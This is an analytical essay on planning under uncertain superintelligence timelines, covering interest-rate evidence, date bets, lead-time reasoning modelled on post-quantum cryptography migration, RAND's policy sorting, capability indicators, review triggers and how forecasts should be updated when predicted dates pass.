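Perhaps the new models disappointed investors and made fast growth or extinction seem less likely, as Andrews and Farboodi's model implies. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* instead suggests that investors expected slightly more growth and so thought the US government more likely to repay its debts. Safer bonds pay lower yields, so good news about AI could also lower rates.

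The theory itself has drawn objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that if economic growth brought more of today's goods, people would have less reason to save, but new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, might give them more. People who agreed with L Rudolf L might also save more, to own capital before their wages disappeared, which would push rates down.

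Chow and colleagues thought the low interest rates of early 2023 meant that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026 Halperin still thought that markets were not predicting explosive growth in the next five or ten years, though he said one could not tell from rates whether they expected milder growth, such as 5% a year. Rates are therefore decent evidence against a widespread belief that transformation is imminent, but they are poor evidence of when it would happen.

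With rates this high, saving pays better than it has for years if the future turns out to be ordinary. At 2.95%, $10,000 in ten-year bonds grows to about $13,400 in today's money.

### Why bets on the date are hard to make fair

A bet should show how strongly people believe their own forecasts. In a discussion of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against early dates. But someone who expects superintelligence to make money useless gains nothing by winning after it arrives, so the sceptic has to pay first. The believer pays back a larger sum later if superintelligence hasn't arrived.

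Suppose the sceptic pays the believer $1,000 now, to be repaid in three years, with all sums adjusted for inflation. The sceptic gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in that time and could earn 2.95% a year on government bonds, so the sceptic needs a repayment of at least $1,212 to do as well on average. The believer could borrow $1,000 from a bank at 8% a year and owe $1,260. If superintelligence made money useless, neither debt would matter, so the believer has no reason to promise the sceptic more than $1,260.

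That leaves only $48 between the two limits, and a small risk that the believer can't repay would wipe out the sceptic's gain. The bet would also reveal very little about how likely the believer thinks superintelligence is. Their limit is $1,260 whether they put the chance at 30% or 90%, because the bank loan costs the same in both cases. The reader who made the offer replies that believers should take the cheap bank loans first and then the bet. That could work for someone who wants to borrow more than banks will lend.

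Ordinary bets work better when both people expect money to keep its value. Someone who bets at even odds that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 presumably thinks the chance is above 50%. The two sides still need a definition they can both apply and a judge they both trust. Refusing to bet proves little, since many people who are confident in a forecast dislike gambling or can't afford to lose.

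### A test for steps that are hard to undo

Before people take a step that is hard to reverse, it helps to ask whether they could live with the choice both if superintelligence arrived next year and if it arrived ten years later than expected. It doesn't have to be the best choice in both cases.

| Step | If it arrives next year | If it arrives ten years later than expected | An easier step to undo |
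|---|---|---|---|
| Leave university for a job | A year of pay and experience | Years of competing for work without a degree | Take a leave of absence |
| Spend a retirement fund | The person has enjoyed the money | Little to live on, and less time to rebuild it | Save less each month |
| Borrow heavily to spend now | The debt may not matter, or may still be due | The debt is due, with interest | Borrow only what a normal income can repay |
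| Start a six-year doctorate | One year of study and perhaps a paper | Several years in which to use the degree | Choose a programme that awards a master's degree on the way |

Spending a retirement fund fails the first question for almost anyone who will need the money. A doctorate usually passes it, and also passes the second if the student would enjoy the first year or learn something useful from it. Whether leaving university passes depends more on the person. A student with savings, a good job and a place to return to could accept a ten-year delay much more easily than one who would have to start again.

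## Planning in governments, companies and funding bodies

A student usually gets one chance to choose a degree, but a government or large company can make many preparations for superintelligence and start each at a different time. It can choose the starting dates without knowing when superintelligence will arrive if it knows how long each preparation takes, how much harm each would prevent, and roughly how likely superintelligence is to arrive in the next few years.

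### Working back from the lead time

Suppose an agency wants defences that cost 10 and take four years to build. If AI arrives before they are ready, the agency loses 100, and the chance of arrival within those four years is 20%. On a quick calculation, the expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20. That is more than the defences cost, so the agency should start building them.

The answer is right, but the reasoning is faulty. Defences that take four years to build cannot help if AI arrives in the second year, unless half-built defences give some protection. The agency faces that expected loss of 20 because it did not start earlier. Starting today protects it from the fifth year onwards.

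The agency therefore has to estimate what it would lose by starting a year later, which would leave the defences missing in the fifth year. A 20% chance over four years is about 5.4% a year, so the chance that AI first arrives in the fifth year is about 4.3%. Multiplying this by the loss of 100 gives an expected loss of 4.3, or 3.4 in today's money at 5% interest.

Waiting also saves about 1, because the agency would pay the 10 a year later and, if AI arrived during that year, would not pay for defences it could never have finished. Since 3.4 is more than 1, the agency should start now. At these odds, the same is true for defences that cost up to about 34. If they cost more, the agency should wait until arrival looks more likely or find cheaper defences.

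Waiting can be the better choice if the agency expects better information. Suppose it will learn in a year whether it needs the defences. Without that news, starting now is better than waiting by 2.4, so waiting is better only if there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the news will save the agency from spending the 10. Learning which defences work could be worth more, because an agency that builds the wrong ones loses its money and is still unprotected.

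The agency may be able to avoid the choice. If the first year's work costs only 1, the agency can do that work now and wait for the news before deciding whether to spend the other 9.

Some organisations would rather have a deadline. They can set one by deciding what risk of being caught unprepared they will accept, finding the date by which a forecast reaches that risk, and subtracting the time they need to prepare. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 reached 10% in 2027, so an agency that accepted a 10% risk and needed four years should have started in 2023. It can still start now, but it also needs a quicker measure to use until those preparations are finished.

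### Replacing the world's encryption

Governments and companies already plan this way for large quantum computers, whose arrival date is also unknown. A large enough one could break public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages and software. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Organisations now have to find every place where they use the old methods and replace them.

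They can lose secrets before a quantum computer exists, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have the machine. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca therefore argued that systems protecting long-term secrets need to change sooner than others, as Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, explains. The rule that bears his name appears in slides by Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*:

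X + Y > Z.

X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years the migration to new encryption takes, and Z is how many years it will be until someone can break the old encryption. On the last day of the migration, Y years from now, the organisation may still send a message using the old encryption, and that message must stay secret for another X years. If X + Y is greater than Z, an attacker who recorded the message will be able to read it before those X years are over, so the organisation should act now.

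*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that payment-card data must stay secret for about five to ten years, and that cloud-based payment systems take between a few months and two years to migrate. A card company that needs five years of secrecy and one year to migrate must start migrating at least six years before the threat to its encryption arrives. It can wait if the threat is ten years away but not if it is five years away, so its managers have to take the forecast into account.

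A hospital that must keep records secret for 30 years and needs five years to migrate has a total of 35 years. It should start now whether the threat is five or 30 years away, so it has a firm reason to act without knowing the date.

If Y alone is greater than Z, the old encryption will fail before the organisation can replace it, and Mosca warns that there will be no quick fix. He also warns that a rushed migration is expensive and disruptive and leads to insecure systems. The simple calculation for the agency left out these problems of starting late.

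The inequality treats Z as a known number. *GAUGE* (2026) replaces it with a probability distribution and finds that an organisation should migrate once the chance of arrival passes a threshold. Any official deadline therefore implies an accepted level of risk. NIST had planned to end the use of the old public-key methods in 2035. On the forecasts that *GAUGE* uses, and with three years for migration, that date implied accepting a risk of about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years and about 83% for thirty years. Setting one date for everyone was therefore reasonable for the five-year data but far too late for the thirty-year data.

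The US government has since brought its deadlines forward. The executive order published in June covers the most important federal systems outside national security (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency sets the rules for national security systems and gave the deadlines for them in October (NSA, 2026).

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial national security systems must support quantum-resistant methods |
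| End of 2027 | NIST completes a trial migration on some of its own systems |
| By 2030 | Agencies phase out older national security systems that cannot support the new methods |
| End of 2030 | The most important other federal systems use the new methods to agree on keys |
| End of 2031 | The same systems use the new methods for digital signatures |

Officials are also drafting a rule that would make government contractors comply by the end of 2030. NIST says these dates "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

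Mosca's rule helps explain why the deadline for keys comes before the deadline for signatures. A spy can record a message now and decrypt it later, but a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. For most signatures, X is therefore close to zero. The exception is a device that checks signatures on its own software and is hard to update. For its owner, X is the device's whole working life, which is why the NSA wants buyers to deal with such equipment early.

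### The December warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Their joint statement describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says that they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had expected to take several more years to replace their own encryption, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Three days before the disclosure, NSA (2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately.

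People had been planning for a quantum computer, but the new threat came from AI. The preparation was the same for both, so an organisation that had started early was also better prepared for the AI threat, which it had not predicted.

The replacement may not be permanent either. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method does not break the standards in practice, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Security officials therefore want crypto-agility, the ability to change a system's encryption again without rebuilding everything.

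The case for waiting until the mathematics settles is weaker when someone is intercepting the data, according to an observation cited in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026). A company can usually build a factory a year later, but it can't go back and protect a message that a spy has already recorded. For organisations with less sensitive data, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still recommends a "measured approach", which fits Mosca's warning about rushing.

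### What carries over to superintelligence

Planners can use the same method for superintelligence by listing what they depend on, estimating how long each change would take, and beginning with the changes that take longest. In the earlier treaty example, the counterpart to Mosca's X is the two-year gap before superintelligence, which is added to the four years of negotiation just as a hospital adds secrecy time to migration time.

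The analogy is much weaker when planners have to decide what to do. A bank replacing its encryption has published standards to follow, and an engineer can check whether a given server uses them. Forethought's list of preparations for an intelligence explosion includes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, making sure the people who control AI are responsible, and designing institutions for the rights of digital minds. No test can show when a country has enough responsible leaders. The lead-time calculation depends on Y, which nobody can estimate with much confidence without a clear finishing point.

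Planners may also make the wrong preparations. Many organisations could adopt the new encryption because it works against a known kind of attack, but a safety rule written for today's AI systems might have no effect on a system built on different principles. This strengthens the case for waiting for better information, at least before writing detailed rules.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a way to choose what to start now. Some problems can be left to a well-behaved superintelligence, which might solve them better and faster than people could today. Putting these off may do little harm, if people can trust the AI that takes them over. Other work, including the power-sharing agreements and the reform of slow institutions described earlier, has to come before superintelligence because delay may make it impossible.

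One proposal, which is comparatively easy to specify, is to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. An official can list those rules, estimate how long each would take to amend, and work back from there, as with encryption.

### RAND's sorting of policies

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through an entirely different technology. For governments, these include expert staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. A team that knows how to test AI can learn to test a new kind, so it would still be useful if today's methods stopped working.

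Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon are based on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it will arrive later. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state these assumptions openly, so that they know which policies to reconsider when forecasts change.

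Officials can support the measures in the first group without agreeing on a date, because those measures would be useful on any timeline. They still have to compare costs, since a government cannot afford everything that would be useful. Knowing that an AI testing centre would be useful in both 2030 and 2050 does not show that it is a better use of money than a hospital.

Sarma and colleagues match each area of policy to the evidence that should guide it. Security plans depend on what AI can do before it goes on sale, so governments need access to unreleased models. They also need staff who can judge whether a dangerous ability shown in a test could be used in a real attack.

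Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for research and industry, regardless of the forecasts. Research programmes take years to mature, and computing facilities take years to buy and build. A government that cut its programmes after a late forecast and revived them after an early one would set them back each time. This argument is convincing for training scientists but less so for subsidies that speed up frontier AI, because those may bring superintelligence closer. A government that thought an early arrival dangerous would have to consider how such spending might affect the date.

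Economic policy can wait until AI's effects are visible, provided that governments have already set up benefits and training for people who lose their jobs to it. They need to prepare in advance because the legislation takes years. Sarma and colleagues add a political reason, which is that voters may stop supporting investment in AI if the government has no credible plan for these people.

### Too late or too early

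RAND's sorting is partly an answer to the argument that preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early. Supporters of that argument say that if AI turns out to be late, a government that built testing laboratories and hired experts in the 2020s would still have them in 2050.

The reply is that early preparation can do harm beyond wasting money. Badly designed rules could favour large firms, restrict open-source developers and hamper people who use current AI to defend computer networks. Money spent on speculative dangers also can't be spent on present ones.

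Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that do reasonably well in many futures, without choosing a side. On security, however, they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building a testing centre too soon. The two positions are compatible if the security argument is about particular measures. Building a testing centre early does little harm because it costs little and restricts nobody. But a licensing law for all AI developers could do a lot of harm if it came ten years too soon, so its supporters need stronger evidence of an early date.

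Some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. Sarma and colleagues admit that if those leaders are right, governments would have to complete much of the recommended preparation in far less time, or it would come too late. They add that most of their own research agenda would not matter on the shortest timelines. They take this as a reason for urgency and advise starting with whatever can be done quickly.

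That advice deserves more weight after the November forecasts than it did when it was written. A new testing agency could take years to recruit its staff, but a minister can decide within weeks who would be in charge during an AI emergency, and an existing agency can ask for access to unreleased models. If superintelligence came in 2028, the country might have to rely mostly on quick measures like these.

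### Planning to be wrong

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, argued that long-range predictions about national security will keep failing, even if forecasters improve their methods. He considered planning for several scenarios good practice, but said it wouldn't prevent surprises, because the real future might not be among them. He concluded that defence departments should also prepare for their predictions to fail.

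His main remedies make an organisation quicker and easier to redirect. He wanted the military to shorten the time between having an idea and using the equipment, so that it could leave some decisions until later. He also wanted factories that could change what they make, equipment that could serve several purposes, and more equipment with a short lifespan. Competing approaches would help too, since one might work where another failed.

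The agency with the four-year lead time can calculate how much building faster is worth. If it could build its defences in two years, the chance of AI arriving before they were ready would fall from 20% to about 11%, and the expected loss in that period from 20 to 11. The agency could therefore justify paying up to about 9 extra for the faster version, which is almost as much as the defences cost. A better forecast might help the agency choose what to build, but it would not protect the agency during those years.

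A research funder could apply the same idea by approving reviewers and budgets in advance, so that a grant takes weeks to award instead of a year. It could also give more short, renewable grants. But researchers who cannot count on funding for more than a year may avoid long and difficult problems, and some useful safety research may involve such problems.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argue that the US government should plan now for a national security crisis driven by AI, although nobody knows whether or when one will come. Sarma and colleagues similarly compare such a crisis to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on how likely they are. Plans for hard cases also tend to produce tools that are useful in easier ones.

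AI has more than one worst case, so assuming the worst does not help a government decide whether to slow its own companies down or speed them up. It might slow them down for fear that an AI system will escape control, or speed them up for fear that a rival country will get superintelligence first. Assuming the worst is much more useful for contingency plans and exercises, because a government can prepare for both dangers on paper before it has to act on either.

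### Commitments that timing can ruin

Some organisations cannot stay flexible because they have already signed contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments would equal about thirteen years of revenue.

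Anthropic expects to grow. Its revenue rose by 47% in that quarter, and four more quarters of the same growth would bring quarterly revenue to nearly $80 billion. The commitments would then equal less than three years of revenue. But growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before, and nobody knows how much further it will slow.

Such a bet can fail. For example, a hypothetical firm agrees to pay 100 a year for computing power for seven years. It earns 60 a year until its AI can do a much wider range of work, and 200 a year after that.

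| Better AI comes after | Losses before it comes | Total profit over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 560 |
| 3 years | 120 | 280 |
| 5 years | 200 | 0 |

If lenders will cover losses of only 100, the firm runs out of money after two and a half years. It goes bankrupt in the second case, even though the contract would have made a profit of 280. Its managers could be right about what AI will do and still lose the company by misjudging the date by six months.

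An AI company could sign shorter contracts for computing power, but those usually cost more. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. A company could also plan to rent out computing power it did not need. That would work if its own products sold badly while other AI companies did well, but if demand for AI fell everywhere, many firms would have spare capacity at once and rents would fall.

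Buying too little computing power is also a risk. If better AI came after one year and the firm lacked the capacity to run it, rivals would win the customers. The $895 billion is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is sure superintelligence will arrive early. The company could pay its bills with revenue from much less capable AI if enough customers bought it in time.

Large financial commitments can also make companies less willing to slow down. A company that owes money for computing power every month has a strong reason to oppose a long pause, even if its leaders think a pause would be safer. A government that wants to keep a pause possible would need to know how much the leading companies have promised to pay, when the payments are due, and who would bear the losses if development stopped.

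## Revising the plan: indicators, triggers and dates that pass

An agency that starts with a cheap year of work and holds back the rest of its money has to decide what news to wait for. It can watch the developments that forecasters react to. These are a better choice than the next forecast, because forecasts have moved by years within a few months.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues list five kinds of indicator and also suggest tracking time horizons. The table gives a recent value for each. The FrontierMath score, the share of work tasks and the lower time horizon come from Todd, and the training costs come from Sarma and colleagues.

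| Indicator | Recent value | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | 94% on FrontierMath, September 2026 | Whether today's methods can solve unfamiliar problems | Further progress, since the scale is nearly used up |
| AI research done by AI | 26% led by AI at Anthropic, September 2026 | Whether AI is speeding up its own development | How hard the remaining work is to automate |
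| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 to 27 hours in late 2026, by different estimates | Progress on long software tasks with checkable results | Performance on untidy work |
| Economic use | AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 | How far AI has spread | What unreleased models can do |
| Computing investment | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading training run, early 2026 | The resources behind new models | Whether the money will buy ability |
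| Security-relevant abilities | Unreleased models found weaknesses in internet encryption, December 2026 | Which dangers already exist | Whether an attacker could use them |

An indicator stops being useful once AI nears the top score. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described leading models as well below expert level on the FrontierMath test, but by September AI had solved almost all of it. They recommend following several imperfect indicators at once and checking them more than once a year.

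### How much AI research AI does

Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant indicator of a rapid gain in ability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by the company's own count, its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

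The percentage is easy to misread because each additional point adds more speed than the one before. Suppose AI did its share instantly and gave no help with the rest. The whole job would go 1.35 times as fast at 26%, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% would therefore add more speed than going from nothing to 50%, but the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

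OpenAI's figures show that its agents perform unevenly across research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

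An experiment avoids some of the problems with staff reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and its result excludes any speed-up that Opus 4.6 already provides over working without AI.

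Work that requires judgment may hold research back. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Later in November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

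### What time horizons leave out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the previous leading model. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

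A larger dispute is over whether estimated horizons match performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a general index of AI ability to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. He calculated that this was 133 times the horizon OpenAI's agents achieved on actual work inside the company, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on that work. At 80% success, he found that the same models' estimated horizon was still 33 times as long.

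Part of the gap may come from unclear instructions or jobs that nobody could have finished, so 12 minutes probably understates what the models can do. Still, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A firm deciding whether to replace staff should give such results more weight than METR's horizon. A security agency has more reason to watch the horizon, because an attacker can often try many times and see immediately whether an attempt worked.

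### Have RAND's triggers already gone off?

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that prompts a review or an action. Choosing one early lets people agree on what would change their minds before money and reputations are at stake. Without a trigger, officials can treat each new AI ability as a small step from the last and never reach a point where they must act.

Sarma and colleagues say, for example, that planners who expect advanced AI to take a long time to arrive should revise that assumption if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

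Two working weeks are about 80 hours. If the 50% horizon has doubled every four months since Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, it is now about 68 hours, and AI has almost met the first condition. At an 80% success rate, the same growth from the two estimates in the table would meet the condition between spring 2027 and spring 2028. RAND's wording doesn't specify a success rate, so a single success on a project with unusually clear tests might already count.

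By Anthropic's figure of 26%, AI is about halfway to meeting the second condition. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment of the company, describes research as "assisted" and says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But "substantially automated" is too vague to settle which work counts, and someone who counted all work that AI does under human direction could get a much higher share.

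Planners don't need to settle the question before acting, because RAND suggests only that they reconsider an assumption. That takes little effort, and AI is close enough to both conditions to justify doing it now.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as tripwires. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances. They therefore recommend triggers for reassessment but advise against committing to a specific response.

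A government could follow this advice by holding a review and still change nothing. It could instead choose a default action that goes ahead unless a named person gives public reasons to stop it. That would leave room for judgment, but someone would have to defend a decision not to act.

### Writing a trigger that leaves time to act

Suppose a security agency fears AI that can independently carry out attacks that would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours of work. An evaluator tests models every three months, a minister needs a month to decide, and new defences take eight months to build, so the response could take a year. If the length of attack that AI can carry out doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the agency has to set its trigger at 20 hours. If the doubling time falls to three months, the trigger has to be 10 hours.

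| Part of the trigger | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | "Experts" | An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models, every three months |
| What counts | "AI becomes dangerous" | The evaluator can't rule out 80% success on secret 20-hour attack tasks |
| Who decides | "The government" | A named minister, within a month |
| What follows | "Appropriate measures" | The defence programme starts unless the minister publishes reasons to wait |
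| If there is no result | Nothing | A missed or withheld test counts as a crossing |

The words "can't rule out" matter because measurements are so uncertain. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

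METR's range for Anthropic includes values above and below a doubling, so its report does not establish whether there was a doubling. An evaluator who had to be sure of a doubling before raising the alarm would not raise it on this evidence. That rule makes sense if a false alarm would do more harm than a late response. If a late response would do more harm, it makes sense to raise the alarm unless the evaluator can rule out a doubling, and under that rule the evaluator would raise it.

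Companies also have reasons to measure their own progress generously or strictly, depending on the consequences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met its September goal of an automated research intern, which it describes as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If reaching such a goal obliged a company to stop training, its staff might give those interventions much more weight. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would help if the evaluators can also publish their findings.

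A trigger should also be an event that would change people's forecasts. In a METR pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Assuming that AI outperformed people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. High scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many already expected them. The survey was tiny, and the most informative of the results it asked about could come too late for anyone who needs a year to respond, so an agency may have to act on an earlier, weaker sign.

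### What to believe when a date passes

If a predicted event hasn't happened by a certain date, forecasters can remove the probability they gave to earlier dates and scale up the rest. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive before January 2029. If it doesn't, the remaining probabilities add up to 72%, and dividing each by 0.72 makes them add up to 100% again.

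| AI arrives | Forecast in early 2026 | If it hasn't arrived by January 2029 | If it hasn't arrived by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| By January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| By January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the AI has not arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives during the presidential term starting then rises from 35% to 49%, even though the median moves about two years later, from the end of 2030 to early 2033. A government that relaxed in 2029 because the early forecast seemed to have failed would do so just as the chance of arrival within four years, under the same forecast, had risen. If that term also passed without the AI, the chance for the following term would fall to 35%.

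The calculation assumes that the forecast was sound, but a passing date is also evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a planner trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 while the other gave 5%. The first gave non-arrival a 72% chance and the second gave it 95%. The planner's trust in the first should therefore become

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.95) = 43%.

Trust in the first forecaster falls only from 50% to 43% because that forecaster also thought arrival was unlikely. If the forecaster had given a 90% chance of arrival, trust would have fallen to about 10%.

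### Do people move too quickly towards early dates?

If the AI had arrived, trust in the first forecaster would have risen from 50% to 85%. Before the date, the planner gives arrival a 16.5% chance, the average of the two forecasts. The average trust across the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.165 × 85% + 0.835 × 43%, or 50%, the same as the planner's initial trust.

The possible revisions to any well-made forecast also average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, but they need not be equally large. A forecast date can have a high chance of moving slightly later and a low chance of moving much earlier.

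Tadepalli complains that people respond more strongly to evidence for early dates, such as METR's report on Anthropic, and calls their reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". Good forecasting would produce some asymmetry. If Kokotajlo's 28% were spread evenly over three years, a month without news should lower it by less than one percentage point. Few people would announce such a small change, but a surprising report could justify a large one that many people would notice.

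The longer record suggests that forecasters used to revise their dates too slowly. Forethought notes that the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. One surprise could explain a single large revision, but a long series of revisions in the same direction usually means that forecasters should have revised further at the start.

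Tadepalli's complaint is stronger for what happened after METR's report. By late November, people had also seen OpenAI's much lower estimate of how much AI helped its researchers, and the poor results on tasks that need judgment. Anyone who moved their date earlier on 5 November should then have moved it at least slightly later, unless they had already expected this evidence. If people overreacted, their dates should tend to move later over the next few months, which anyone can check.

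Forecasters can have reason to move their dates later even when AI progress speeds up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought it might reach eight hours by August, and it hadn't, so progress was still slower than the fastest forecasts required.

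### Stating a date in public

Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and some treated its authors' later dates as a retreat from it. The AI Futures Project wrote to the publications whose articles it thought were wrong. Only one replied, and it denied making an error.

Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that this kind of reporting could discredit more than one group. Academics who name a year may mean it as a median, but he thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027. If transformative AI did not arrive until 2035, people who had warned about it might have lost much of their influence by the time governments needed their advice.

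In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland defends concrete scenarios because he thinks a story "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely, though. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being true. The AI 2027 group wrote two endings partly because it worried that one would make it look too confident. But when Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later during the writing, the group kept 2027, partly because changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

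Many people read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show how many prepared for anything because of it. A scenario doesn't need a year in its title, since readers can dispute a sequence of events just as well without one. Lifland and colleagues also put a year in the title of the group's November update, which announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all". In the text they gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so a reader who saw only the title would be badly prepared for 2028.

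A more careful statement of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast might read: "As of January 2026, there is a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by January 2029, and a 24% chance that it still won't exist in January 2037. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives in the next four years will be about 49%." A forecaster should also say whether the figures assume that nobody slows development.

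Reporters will shorten a forecast, so the forecaster should start with the part that makes sense on its own. Readers who see only "a 28% chance by January 2029" in a headline can still understand it, and they will know in advance that the date will probably pass without the event.
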